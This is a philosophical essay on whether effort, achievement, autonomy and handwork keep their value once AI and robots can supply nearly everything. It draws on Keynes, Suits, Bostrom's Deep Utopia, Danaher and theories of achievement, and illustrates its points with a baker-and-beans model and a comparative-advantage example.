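# Human-scale life, effort and agency in a world of abundant AI

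## What is being asked, and what a human-scale life is

For about a century and a half, writers on economics, craft and philosophy have asked what people would do if machines did all the necessary work, and whether such a life could be a good one. AI makes the question more pressing, because it may take over thinking and planning as well as lifting and sewing. Most of the issues arise in the example of a woman who lives in a comfortable town some decades from now. She gets up early to bake bread, spends part of the afternoon mending a coat, and grows beans behind the house. A machine in her house could do all three better, immediately and at no cost to her. She and her neighbours know this, and most of the neighbours leave such things to machines.

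Nobody would call her life bad, but it is harder to say whether her neighbours have lost anything. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has in effect answered that they have not. In November 2025 he predicted that work would become optional within ten to twenty years, Fortune (2025) reported. He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the backyard when the shop sells them, which is much harder but which some people do because they like it. That may well describe the woman's motive, but it describes little of her situation. Most people who grow vegetables today live in a world that depends on them in other ways, and their tomatoes may be better than the shop's. Without those two conditions, it is less obvious that liking the work is all that matters.

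At least five things might be at stake, and each can survive or fail separately. The first is achievement, since the loaf is hard to get right and she got it right. The second is control over her own life, because she decides what to plant instead of leaving it to a helper that knows her tastes better than she does. The third is understandable technology, as she can see how the coat fits together and why it tore. The fourth is working with her hands. The fifth is being needed, which is already weak in this case because no one in town would go without if she stopped growing beans tomorrow.

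### The terms

A *singularity* is a period in which AI becomes far more capable than humans and changes the world faster than people can follow; "post-singularity" describes the world after it. *Abundance* is a condition in which machines supply nearly all goods and services with almost no human effort. Either could happen without the other, since a century of gradual automation might produce abundance without a singularity, and a singularity might leave most people poor.

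A *human-scale life* is one whose tasks, tools, surroundings and groups are small and simple enough for an unenhanced person to both understand and affect. A peasant with a wooden plough and no say in village affairs met only the first condition well, understanding much of their world but having little effect on it. The tools can be old or new. A bicycle qualifies, and so would a new device that its owner could open up and fix. *Legible technology* means tools and systems whose users can predict, repair or explain how they behave.

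*Agency* is the power to bring about outcomes through one's own choices and actions. *Autonomy* is governing one's own life by one's own reasons, without being steered by others. A gardener whose digital assistant quietly shapes what she will want to plant still grows a crop, so she has agency, but she has less autonomy than before. A castaway may govern his own life but have little power to bring about what he wants. Wealth guarantees neither agency nor autonomy. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich observed that prisoners in rich countries often have more things and services than their families, yet have no say in how things are made and cannot decide what to do with them.

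Something has *instrumental value* if it is worth having or doing as a means to something else. Bread has instrumental value because it feeds people. Something has *final value* if it is worth having or doing for its own sake; friendship is a common example. *Process value* is the value of doing an activity, apart from its result. In baking, it includes whatever is good about kneading the dough, but not the value of the loaf. A *shortcut* is a way of getting the result without doing the activity.

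An activity can have process value without having final value. Suppose that kneading is good for the woman because it calms her. Its value doesn't depend on the loaf, so it counts as process value, but kneading is still a means to calm, and a pill that calmed her equally well would do instead. An activity is safe from replacement by a better method only if doing it is worth something for its own sake. Many defences of handwork and effort look weaker once one asks which of the two kinds of value they rely on.

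### Where the question comes from

William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist, argued in the 1880s that some work is a curse and some is close to a blessing, depending on whether the worker can hope for rest, a product worth having, and pleasure in the work itself. He wanted machines to minimise unattractive labour, and he thought that people who no longer feared for their living would use machinery less and return to handiwork because they enjoyed it.

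The economist John Maynard Keynes was less sure of that. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a hundred years people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times better off, and that their "permanent problem" would then be how to use their freedom "wisely and agreeably and well". He pointed to the wives of well-off men, many of whom, he wrote, no longer found it amusing enough to cook, clean and mend when they didn't have to, but could find nothing more amusing to do. If Keynes was right, the woman with the beans is a rare type. But his evidence was thin. It was his own impression of women who had few careers open to them, so boredom with housework may not have been their main trouble. He also expected people to be glad of small duties and routines, and thought that sharing out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks would put the problem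 off for a long time.

In the 1970s the argument turned to the scale of tools and institutions. The economist E. F. Schumacher's essay *Buddhist Economics*, first published in 1966 and included in his widely read collection *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), gave work three functions: to develop a person's faculties, to join people in a common task, and to produce the goods that a decent existence requires. Automation produces the goods but does not fulfill the other two functions. In the same years, Illich wanted tools that people work with rather than tools that work for them.

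The philosopher Bernard Suits pushed the supposition much further in his dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978). In his Utopia, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) describes it, anyone who wants a house need only think of one, and mind-reading machines will build it. Suits concluded that playing games would be the only worthwhile activity there. To reach that conclusion, he had to remove every kind of scarcity, moral and erotic as well as economic. Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, note that on his account art, love and friendship would disappear too. A reader who doubts that friendship depends on scarcity need not accept that only games would remain.

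Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, brought AI into the discussion with a series of blog posts on what he called Fun Theory, published from December 2008 into January 2009. He asked how much challenge, self-reliance and human company the designers of a good future should leave in it. He proposed removing low-quality work to make room for better work, while keeping difficulty itself.

In *Automation and Utopia*, John Danaher (2019) separated the automation of work from the automation of the rest of life, which earlier writers had tended to treat together. He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. He worries much more about automation outside work, which may block achievement, make the world opaque, capture attention, undermine autonomy and turn people into passive recipients of benefits. The book opens by announcing that human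 obsolescence is imminent. In an interview, Futures Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher admitted that this was somewhat hyperbolic and said he meant that people are becoming less useful in making changes in the world.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes the most extreme version, a *post-instrumental condition* in which no practical purpose requires human effort and technology can also remake human nature. He argues that even most of the purposes people pursue in their leisure would not require effort. Keynes's remedy of sharing out the remaining work would not help, because no work would remain. Any reassurance from the older writers has to be checked against this case.

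### Four meanings of "must"

Someone who claims that a good future must preserve human-scale life, or one of the goods in it, could mean any of four things:

1. Every good life needs it (the *necessity* reading).
2. A good world must contain some of it, though not in every life (the *presence* reading).
3. Everyone must be free to choose it (the *option* reading).
4. It is useful only as a safeguard during the transition to a world with advanced AI (the *safeguard* reading).

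The necessity reading makes the strongest claim and is the easiest to refute, since one plainly good life without the thing in question is enough. A person too ill to dig or sew, who spends her days in music and conversation, seems to refute it for handwork, though not for autonomy. Schumacher comes close to a necessity claim when he writes, on behalf of his Buddhist economist, that nothing can replace disciplined work. Bostrom leans the other way. As Matthew Hammerton's 2024 review of *Deep Utopia* presents his case, lives in which effort achieves nothing might still be rich enough in pleasure, beauty and engagement to make up for some loss of meaning. Hammerton replies that this argument needs an account of how to weigh such goods against each other, which Bostrom does not supply. That seems right, and anyone confident that the loss would be too great needs such an account too.

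A few villages of bakers and menders would satisfy the presence reading, much as a few forests would satisfy a wish that wilderness exist. But people would have to live in those villages, and if nobody wanted to, a government that kept the villages going for the good of the world would be treating the villagers as exhibits.

The option reading avoids this, because it can hold in a world where no one takes up the option. Illich took a broadly similar position. He denied that he was proposing a Utopia and wanted a procedure by which each community could choose its own arrangements. But permission alone does not make the woman's life a real option. She also needs flour, a patch of ground, someone to teach her to darn, and perhaps some neighbours who live as she does. Even that would not be enough for some goods, such as being needed, which nobody can simply choose because it depends on what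 other people do when the machine is also available.

On the safeguard reading, the value is purely instrumental and temporary. People who can still grow food, repair a pump and run a meeting have something to fall back on if AI systems fail or the people who control them abuse their position. Once that danger has passed, the woman's neighbours could forget how to bake without losing anything.

Arguments on this subject often switch from one reading to another. If gardeners today were found to be happier than other people, that would be some reason to keep gardens available. It would not show that every good life needs a garden, and it would have no bearing on whether a town could feed itself in an emergency. There is also no reason to expect one reading to fit all five goods, since autonomy is much more plausibly necessary than darning.

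### What the question takes for granted

At the end of 2026, AI already equals or beats skilled people at many tasks done on a computer. Robots have improved more slowly at manual work, though faster than some specialists expected. They mastered one set of household challenges for humanoid robots within months. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the designer had assumed inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both by vision alone, after training on hundreds of demonstrations by a human operator. The AI company Anthropic found in mid-2026 that language models mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks by supervising a separately trained controller; results later in the year were stronger. Most industrial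 robots in use still followed scripts or a remote operator when the research group Epoch AI assessed the field in 2026. The woman's household machine, which does everything better than she can, is still hypothetical.

A larger supposition is that the AI is safe and that its benefits reach everyone. Bostrom explicitly asks his readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and put the resulting wealth to good use. None of this is assured, and Keynes attached conditions to a far milder forecast (no important wars, no important increase in population). The assumption removes two practical reasons for effort and self-reliance. If a few owners kept what the machines produced, everyone else might need to grow beans to avoid hunger. If the machines were liable to fail or turn against people, people would have reason to keep up old skills. Without these reasons, the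 question is whether effort and self-reliance are worth anything when nothing depends on them. The safeguard reading is the exception, since it concerns the years before anyone can rely on the assumption.

Hammerton expects many readers to consider these questions a low priority for now, and he reports two replies from Bostrom. First, civilisation seems to be nearing a point at which it will have to choose what kind of future it wants. Second, extreme cases work as a "philosophical particle accelerator", which breaks human values into their parts for inspection. Hammerton likes both replies but complains that the book never returns to them. The first reply is stronger if abundance arrives gradually, as Keynes expected, with one group after another escaping economic necessity. Skills, workshops and habits of mutual reliance could then disappear bit by bit, well before anyone had decided whether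 they were worth keeping.

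## How abundance removes the practical reasons for effort

Most human effort is a way of getting something. People work for wages, brush their teeth so as to keep them, and tidy a house because they want to live in a tidy one. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares these necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape, and asks what would become of people without it. He spreads his case that machines could remove it over a long and digressive book, but it comes down to four steps:

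1. People do most of what they do, in their jobs and outside them, largely for the sake of a result.
2. At "technological maturity", when control over nature is close to the greatest possible, machines can deliver almost any such result at least as well as people can, and at almost no cost.
3. Effort has a practical point only if it brings a result that the person would not get as easily without it.
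4. So almost all effort loses its practical point.

Applied only to paid work, the argument leads to *shallow redundancy*. Bostrom argues that even unlimited human wants would not guarantee work for people, because a desire for more goods is not a demand for human labour. If machines build yachts better and more cheaply than people do, a billionaire who orders a longer yacht will employ nobody to build it. The record since Keynes doesn't settle whether growing wants will keep people in work. Bostrom reckons that people work perhaps a quarter less than they used to and have taken most of their gains as consumption, but throughout that period extra consumption needed extra human work because no machine could do the whole job.

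Bostrom treats the loss of jobs as the more superficial problem. According to Hammerton's review, Bostrom's remedy is a culture that teaches people to live well at leisure, through the arts, sport, nature, games and conversation. *Deep redundancy* undermines this remedy because leisure is full of practical purposes too. A gardener wants beans, for example, and an amateur pianist wants to be able to play the piece. If step 2 holds for beans and piano skills as well as for cars, hobbies are open to the same argument as jobs.

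### Exercise, shopping, learning and children

The argument then depends on step 1, which Bostrom supports with cases such as exercise. Someone who runs three times a week may do it for her heart, her figure or her mood. Bostrom imagines shortcuts, including nanobots, microscopic machines that would condition her body while she slept. She would then no longer need to run for the bodily benefits. Gyms suggest that this reason matters a lot, since people who no longer lift things for a living now pay to lift weights, mainly because their bodies suffer if they don't. She could still run for pleasure or company, but perhaps not for the good mood afterwards, because a drug might supply that too.

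EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work*, another interview with Bostrom, raises the question of whether anyone would bother to shop if an algorithm got better results. The algorithm would remove the need to search. A person compares twelve coats to find one that suits her, but a system that knows her taste and measurements could send her that coat. An afternoon in town with a friend would still be pleasant. But shopping differs from running because the machine takes over a choice as well as the physical effort, and she may want to make her own choices even if she makes them worse.

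Learning would continue to require effort for longer than work such as baking, because a machine can bake bread for someone else but cannot understand a theorem for them. A very capable AI removes the usefulness of knowing things, since anyone can ask it, but a person who wants to understand something for its own sake still has to study until a technology can write knowledge into the brain. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says this technology would have to read the present state of a vast number of synapses (the connections between nerve cells), interpret what they encode, work out which changes would add the new knowledge without damaging the old or altering the personality too much, and physically make those changes. He considers this a task for mature superintelligence and says that until then the best methods are the traditional ones, such as reading,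 thinking and talking. After that, only someone who valued the process of finding out would have a reason to study. Bostrom suggests that such a person might ration her discoveries, saving some mysteries like bottles of a rare champagne, because ignorance could become scarce.

Raising children is the hardest case. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, so that parents who did the job themselves might be "slightly harming" their child. Parents would then lose the reason most of them would name first, that their effort benefits the child. They also couldn't justify the effort by their own enjoyment, as a runner can, because the child would bear the harm.

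Bostrom partly answers this when he tells Bi that replacing a parent with a superior robot would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship between two people, even if nobody noticed the switch. This gives the father of a six-year-old a reason to keep parenting, but a weaker one to the father of a newborn, who has hardly any relationship to continue, and it gives no reason to begin one. A stronger reply would question whether the substitute is better at all. If part of what is good for a child is being loved by someone, a machine that feels nothing fails to provide it, however well it soothes and teaches. It is an open question whether a machine could love a child, and the phrase "slightly harming" depends on assuming either that it could or that love matters only through its effects.

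In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis concludes from these cases that much of what people call intrinsically valuable is valuable in large part as a means to other things. That seems right for exercise and shopping. But the cases rely on the reader's sense of what she would still bother to do, which is an imperfect guide to value. People skip things they believe are worth doing, such as reading the books they own, when something easier is at hand.

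### A simple model

The reasoning can be put in terms of three quantities. Let P be the process value of doing a task, R the value of its result, and C its cost in time, tiredness and whatever else the person could have been doing. Without a machine, the alternative to doing the task is going without the result, so doing it is worthwhile if

P + R > C.

Now a machine supplies an equal result free. The person has R whether or not she lifts a finger, so R drops out of the comparison, and doing the task herself is worthwhile only if

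P > C.

The table applies this to two bakers, one keen and one lukewarm, and to a blocked drain. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Task | P | R | C | Gain from doing it, compared with going without (P + R − C) | Gain from doing it, compared with using the machine (P − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf, keen baker | 7 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Loaf, lukewarm baker | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
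| Blocked drain | 1 | 20 | 6 | 15 | −5 |

Before the machine arrives, all three tasks are worth doing, and the drain is the most worthwhile. Afterwards, only the keen baker has a reason to continue. So a task can be extremely important and still be the first one people should drop.

However, nobody in the table is worse off. The keen baker still bakes and ends up with 8. The lukewarm baker goes from 4 to 6 by taking the free loaf, and the owner of the drain goes from 15 to 20. If these were the only effects, abundance would bring only gains and the worry about effort would be a mistake.

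The worry makes sense only if P depends on R. Suppose the keen baker found baking satisfying partly because the household would have no bread without her. When the machine arrives, her process value falls from 7 to 4. Baking now gives her 4 + 6 − 5 = 5 and the free loaf gives her 6, so she sensibly stops baking. She used to have 8, so she has lost 2 units even though she still has her flour, oven and skill. People who think abundance could destroy something valuable are claiming that many activities are like this, while those who think a hobby is enough are claiming that few are. The model cannot show which of them is right, and the answer probably differs between baking and medicine, for example.

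It also shows what the step from shallow to deep redundancy adds. If the calm that comes from kneading makes up 4 of the keen baker's original 7, and a harmless pill supplies that calm, only 3 is left to set against a cost of 5. In deep redundancy, only the part of P that has final value still counts.

Costs can also change. Much of the cost of baking today is time taken from paid work or from rest after it. For a lukewarm baker with no job and a free morning, the cost might be 2 instead of 5, so even a process value of 3 would be enough. But her alternatives for the morning may also have become far more enjoyable, which would raise the cost again. The model therefore doesn't imply that people would stop making an effort, only that the process would have to be worth the cost without counting the results.

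### Whether machines could take only the dull work

In *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti (2026) argues that many people are mistaken about difficulty when they hope machines will take the drudgery and leave the interesting work. He imagines all tasks ranked by complexity. For about 250 years, machines could do only tasks for which someone could write out an exact procedure. Tasks above that limit needed a human, and they included sorting out one's paperwork as well as writing essays. An AI that can do what people do can do both. Borretti places drudgery and meaningful work in the same "complexity class", a computer science term for problems of comparable difficulty, and concludes that there is no "Limit of Drudgery" at which the machines would stop.

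Borretti oversimplifies the past when he says that any task people can design a machine to do is drudgery by definition. Hand-weaving was not drudgery for a weaver who loved it, even though a machine could do it. His conclusion is stronger without this claim, because the division between good and bad work then never matched the division between work that is hard to automate and work that is easy to automate. His conclusion also doesn't require good and bad work to be equally complex, only that both range from simple to complex. The order of automation may even be worse than he supposes. With robots lagging behind, AI could take over writing poems some time before cleaning bathrooms.

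Machines *could* therefore do the meaningful work. Whether they will depends, in Borretti's argument, on what people choose as customers. People see their own work as meaningful and other people's as a means to an end. In his own profession, for example, he enjoys polishing a database interface, but the users just want software that works. If everyone listed the jobs they would like machines to do, he writes, the combined list would contain every job.

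The combined list proves little, since one person who dislikes talking to nurses is enough to put nursing on it. Borretti's evidence that people generally prefer dealing with machines is also thin, and consists mostly of his own taste for driverless taxis. He concedes that nobody yet knows how many readers and listeners would give up human artists for machine work they found equally pleasing. Market preferences also matter only to people who need customers, so they affect a novelist who wants readers but not a woman who bakes for herself. His argument therefore gives good reason to expect shallow redundancy, but it applies to unpaid activity only when that activity needs an audience.

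In a footnote he gives a formula for the customer's choice. A product's utility is a weighted sum of its features, such as price, speed and prestige, and human origin is one of those features. He argues that as machines get cheaper and faster, their advantage on the other features grows until only an "extremist" who puts a very high weight on human origin would choose the human product. But that advantage has a limit, because a price cannot usefully fall below zero and delivery cannot be faster than instant. Rich people also tend to care less about saving another ten dollars, and in a world of abundance everyone is rich. Once a machine-made mug is free and perfect, a mild preference for a potter's mug may be enough to make someone choose it.

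Even with abundant AI, the supply of human work is limited, because human hours don't multiply as machines do. On average, people cannot use more hours of each other's work than they supply. Everyone might own some handmade mugs and have a human music teacher, but nobody could live mainly on handmade goods unless others did without.

### Results that need a particular person

In step 2, machines could deliver almost any result. The exceptions are results that consist partly in a particular person having done the work. A machine can keep a man's promise that there will be a cake at his sister's wedding, but it can't keep his promise to bake the cake himself. In the model, the machine's version of that second result is worth nothing, so the original condition, P + R > C, applies again and he has as much practical reason to make the effort as he did before.

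Bostrom thinks such cases are common. On Clearer Thinking, he agrees with his interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, that a wedding speech by an AI would not meet the obligation, however good the speech. He adds that a tradition may not survive if robots perform its rituals. More generally, he says that if one person cares about satisfying another's wishes, and the other wants them to do something themselves, the first person has a real purpose that no shortcut can serve. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, a request only they can fulfil.

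Alexander is less impressed by a version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. He calls this kind of solution a little gimmicky, which is fair, because the grandmother wanted to be remembered for its own sake, while the pledger wants only to give the climber something to do. A climber who knows this could reasonably ask her to withdraw the pledge. Purposes that people invent just to have them, as in a game, also raise separate problems about achievement.

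Even the natural cases depend on what other people go on wanting. Greenberg mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him but knows people who would rather talk to an AI. If the bride comes to care only that the guests enjoy themselves, the speaker loses his reason to write his own speech. Speeches, promises and rites of remembrance also take up only a small part of most lives now, and it isn't clear that they could expand to fill the days that work and errands leave empty. Bostrom hopes they could. He suggests that people would notice "subtler values" once the urgent ones were out of the way, as stars become visible after sunset. That is possible, but the comparison presupposes that those subtler values exist.

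Goods valued for their human origin are a weaker exception, because the machine's version is still worth something. Parents keep a child's drawing that they would never buy. If a homemade loaf is worth 10 to the baker's brother on his birthday and an identical machine loaf is worth 6, the extra 4 counts in favour of baking. Even the lukewarm baker in the table then has reason to bake, since 3 + 4 exceeds 5. Bostrom suggests that the jobs of priest, prostitute and politician might survive in this way. Politicians may be safer than priests, because a voter who wants a fellow human in office would not accept a machine, while someone who wants a priest with an inner life might accept a conscious one, if such a thing is possible.

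### Rank, wages and being useful

Some things stay scarce however much machines produce. The economist Fred Hirsch called them *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Their value to one person depends on other people not having them, as with the best view in town or a place at the most exclusive university. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want the longest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to build again, and no amount of growth can satisfy both.

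Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, infers that some people would keep working to raise their status. They might, but only if work raised it. If the best view is sold to the highest bidder, whoever owns the most machines will get it. If it is assigned by lottery, effort makes no difference. Effort helps only where a community awards rank for what people do unaided, and there each person moves up by displacing a rival. Positional goods, such as status and the best view, guarantee that people will still want things they cannot have, without necessarily giving them a reason for effort.

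Economists make a more hopeful point about paid work. Under the principle of *comparative advantage*, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on what each gives up to make a product. Suppose that in an hour a machine can bake 1,000 loaves or produce 1,000 engineering drawings, and a person can bake 10 loaves or produce one drawing. The machine gives up one drawing for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the person bakes for an hour, she frees the machine for 36 seconds, in which it makes ten drawings. Even though she bakes a hundred times more slowly than the machine, someone would gain by hiring her for that hour at any wage below the value of those ten drawings.

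Paid work could continue even after machines do everything better than people, as long as machine time is scarce. Wages might even rise while some tasks are still beyond machines. According to a *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor, Bostrom is unsure whether automating most but not all labour would raise or lower wages. People who do the one step in a process that still needs a person can charge a great deal for it, unless everyone who has lost another job is competing to do it too.

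The principle does not stop the wage from falling, however. The baker can never earn more for an hour's work than the price of the 36 seconds of machine time she saves. If an hour of machine time rents for $1,000, that is $10. If machines multiply until an hour rents for $1, it is one cent. Bostrom expects robots eventually to cost less than a human worker's food. Nobody could then live on such a wage, though a person with a share of the machines' income might take the job anyway. She would still earn her pay by making a real contribution, because if she resigned, the town would need another 36 seconds of machine time for each hour she used to work.

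## Achievement when an easier way exists

Saving a machine 36 seconds of baking is a contribution, but few people would call it an achievement. Some achievements also contribute nothing. The first ascent of Everest met no practical need, yet people still count it among the great human feats. So achievement might survive in a world where human effort is of no use to anyone. The keen baker would then have a reason to keep baking whether or not her household needed bread.

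### A climb and a helicopter flight

A helicopter first landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, but climbers still queue to reach it on foot. Whether they are making a mistake depends on what an achievement is and why it is worth having.

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the account in her book *Achievement*. On her view, a person achieves something when she goes through a difficult process that ends in a product, and brings the product about competently. The product can be worthless. Standing on top of a mountain and crossing a finishing line have no value in themselves, yet both can be great achievements, provided they are difficult. Tying a shoelace is not an achievement for most people, but it is for a man with one arm. A passenger who reaches the summit of Everest by helicopter has hardly achieved anything, though the pilot of the first helicopter to get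 there may have. The competence requirement excludes people who succeed while badly confused about what they are doing, but it leaves room for luck. Bradford decided against requiring that the process reliably produce the result, because a runner who beats a large field of very good rivals could not have relied on winning.

People usually avoid difficulty, so it is odd that it should be part of something good. Bradford explains this with *perfectionism*, a theory with roots in Aristotle. Perfectionists hold that a good life consists in exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings, such as reason. Bradford counts the will among these capacities. People use it almost all the time, and most when something is difficult. On this view, a difficult climb is good because it exercises the climber's will, and her reason too, since she has to know what she is doing.

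Bradford's account may make too many things valuable. Washing clothes with a washboard is hard work, and nobody seems to have any reason to do it. Bradford replies that people brew their own beer when better beer is easy to buy, and that one reason not to use a washboard is that most people have more valuable achievements to pursue. Abundance weakens this second point, because someone who no longer has a job or errands might have no more valuable achievement to pursue. On Bradford's account, she would then have a real reason to wash her clothes by hand.

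Thomas Hurka and Tasioulas each wrote half of *Games and the Good*, and they disagree about why difficulty matters. Hurka thinks its value lies mainly in the structure of what a person does, and less in the strain of doing it. In his admittedly artificial way of counting, each goal a person reaches by more than luck is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose a climber gets to the summit by way of two intermediate goals, setting up a high camp and finding a route along the final ridge, and each of those requires two smaller tasks. The four smaller tasks are worth 1 each, the two intermediate goals 3 each and the summit 7, which makes 17. Seven unrelated successes would be worth only 7. The helicopter passenger, who reached only the summit, gets 1 at most. If a storm turns the climber back just below the top, she loses the 7 for the summit and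 keeps 10.

The model explains the value of cleverness better than that of stamina, since a long climb up a snow slope involves few separate steps. Hurka leaves open why people value brute strength in weightlifting but not in a pie-eating contest. Bradford's appeal to the will better explains the value of the climb, though it may not rule out valuing pie-eating for the same reason.

The mere existence of a helicopter makes no difference to the climb on either account. But an easier way can remove the value of the result. Suppose the climber is carrying medicine to a party stranded near the summit. If nobody else can reach them, she saves their lives, and Hurka thinks that this makes the climb better in itself as well as more useful. Once a drone can deliver the medicine in ten minutes, she can still make the same climb, with the same 17 units, but the party will be fine whether or not she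 arrives. Hurka draws the same conclusion about people who farm or practise medicine for its own sake in a world where pressing a button would feed and cure everyone. Their activity would lack the extra value that comes from feeding or curing someone. This extra value is also why he thinks Garry Kasparov deserves less admiration than Nelson Mandela.

If Hurka is right, abundance would limit how valuable achievements can be without abolishing achievement. People like nurses and farmers, whose work has that extra value now, would lose the most, while chess players would lose almost nothing.

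### When the machine does part of the work

Machines at work often take over part of a task, which makes them harder to ignore than a helicopter that a climber could have taken. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) use the term *achievement gap* for the loss that occurs when work still produces something valuable but the people involved can no longer take much credit for it. They judge an achievement by how valuable the output is, how much the person contributed to it other than by luck, how much effort, time and attention she put into it, and whether she did it voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three.

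When a machine fully replaces a worker, the worker loses the achievement along with the job. Workers who keep their jobs may also lose much of the achievement. Danaher and Nyholm compare people who maintain the machines to a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible without performing in it. A warehouse picker who follows an algorithm's route does the physical work but none of the planning. Supervisors keep more of the credit but not necessarily all of it, since the engineers who built the Go program AlphaGo did not work out its moves.

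The same thing could happen in the bean patch. Suppose the woman lets an assistant tell her when to sow, which seedlings to pull up and how much to water. She does all the digging, and the crop is better than last year's, but it is less her achievement because the assistant supplied most of the judgement. The only thing keeping her from going back to the old way is that each piece of advice is good and easy to follow.

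Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates two readings of Danaher and Nyholm's argument. Automation may remove *some* achievements from work, which is plausible but might not matter much. Or it may leave people with fewer achievements overall, which follows only if it removes more than it creates, and they do not show that it does. Scripter also thinks that workers who take orders from a machine have a problem with autonomy more than with achievement. Both points are fair for today's workplaces, but the first is weaker if AI is abundant, because machines could also do any new useful tasks that automation created.

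Danaher and Nyholm suggest some remedies, such as having people add their own carvings to machine-made furniture. They think the ultimate solution may be for people to look for achievement outside work, in hobbies, sport and art, but they concede that automation could open the same gaps there. To keep achievements in their leisure, people would sometimes have to deliberately refuse free, good help, roughly as they do when they play a game.

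### Games and artificial purposes

Bernard Suits wrote *The Grasshopper* partly to answer Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had used games as his chief example of a concept with no strict definition. Suits thought he could supply one. On his definition, someone is playing a game if she meets three conditions:

1. She aims at a state of affairs that someone could describe and bring about without the game, such as a ball being in a hole or a person being on top of a mountain. Suits calls this the *prelusory goal*, from the Latin *ludus*, a game.
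2. She follows rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. Golfers may not carry the ball to the hole, and climbers may not take a helicopter. These are the *constitutive rules*.
3. She accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. This is the *lusory attitude*.

In Suits's own summary, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

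The lusory attitude separates games from hardship. A farmer who harvests with a scythe because he cannot afford a harvester is not playing. If someone gave him a harvester and he kept using the scythe for the sake of scything, he would be playing, even though his movements would be the same. Abundance would turn a lot of work into games in this way, perhaps including baking and mending.

Suits's argument about Utopia builds on the definition. People there have no practical reason to strive for anything, so the only striving left is the kind worth doing for itself, which games provide. One of his characters could get houses by wishing for them but builds them by hand because carpentry takes more skill. Hurka adds that if difficulty is good, then loving an activity for its difficulty is a further good, just as benevolence is good because happiness is. Someone who plays in this spirit gets both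 goods. But Hurka rejects Suits's claim that playing games is the best activity. The claim that nothing else would be worth doing is no more convincing, because a woman who takes the long way home for the view is doing something for its own sake without facing any challenge.

Danaher takes up Suits's idea in *Automation and Utopia*. As Scripter summarises his view, AI could cut people off from the pursuit of knowledge and from moral achievements, leaving them mainly aesthetic activities and games. Danaher considers whether people might merge with machines to remain useful, but he prefers a "virtual" utopia in which they live largely by playing games. He counts an activity as virtual, with or without a headset, if its outcome matters little outside the activity itself. A village cricket league would qualify, and the skill and friendship that people found in it could still be real.

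Bostrom uses the term *artificial purposes* for purposes that people take on to have something to strive for. A shortcut can't fulfill such a purpose if the goal includes the means, as it does when someone promises to bake the wedding cake herself. Other people can also impose artificial purposes, as when a team expects its goalkeeper to play on Saturday, and so can prior commitments, such as a vow to walk to a shrine. A purpose based on other people's expectations is less arbitrary than a private resolution, because the goalkeeper cannot get rid of it just by changing her mind. It starts to look like a gimmick only if the team exists solely to give its members something to do, and few football clubs are founded for that reason.

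Not every obstacle is worth protecting with rules, however. In "High Challenge", one of his Fun Theory posts, Yudkowsky imagines people who play computer games while machines do all the work. The games take effort, so someone writes programs to help players through the hard parts. It then seems wasteful for one programmer to make a game harder while another makes it easier, and people end up staring forever at a screen that displays "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that the goals of a long life have to be good to pursue as well as good to achieve. Curing cancer is not that kind of goal. If a researcher had worked on a cure for twenty years and an alien offered her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because the patients matter far more than her enjoyment of the search. A race is different, as long as the other runners are real, she might lose, and she runs with her own skill and willpower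 instead of pressing a button.

A rough test for telling a good challenge from mere labour is to ask whether a person would be happy to wake up and find the thing done. Someone who wakes to clean laundry has been spared some labour, but a climber who wakes on the summit has missed the climb. The test is harder to apply to a cancer researcher who wakes to find cancer cured, because she should be glad of the cure but might also be right to feel that she had lost something.

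### Objections to chosen difficulty

All these proposals rely on *chosen difficulty*, an obstacle that a person accepts although an easier way exists. Some critics think it pointless when nothing depends on success. In his reply to Hurka, John Tasioulas invents a man called Joe who spends his life counting blades of grass. In Ridge's retelling in *Games and the Good Life* (2021), Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day and fasts every other day. He becomes ten times as good at it as an amateur, and finds it fulfilling but not very enjoyable. He satisfies Suits's definition and his feat is difficult, but it is hard to see anything valuable in it. Ridge adds the real case of a man who grew his fingernails to more than nine metres, which left him in constant pain and unable to open his left hand.

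Bradford can reply that both men exercised their wills to an extraordinary degree and that this has some value even here. Ridge objects that although difficult activity requires people to exercise the will, perfectionists value only the *excellent* exercise of a human capacity, and persisting in something worthless may not be excellent. He admires the perseverance of the man with the fingernails as a character trait but doesn't think growing them was worth anything. He and Tasioulas conclude that overcoming difficulty has value only if the activity is also worthwhile for some other reason, such as being fun or beautiful. Joe's counting seems more worthwhile if he does it in his spare time, enjoys it and competes against others at an annual festival.

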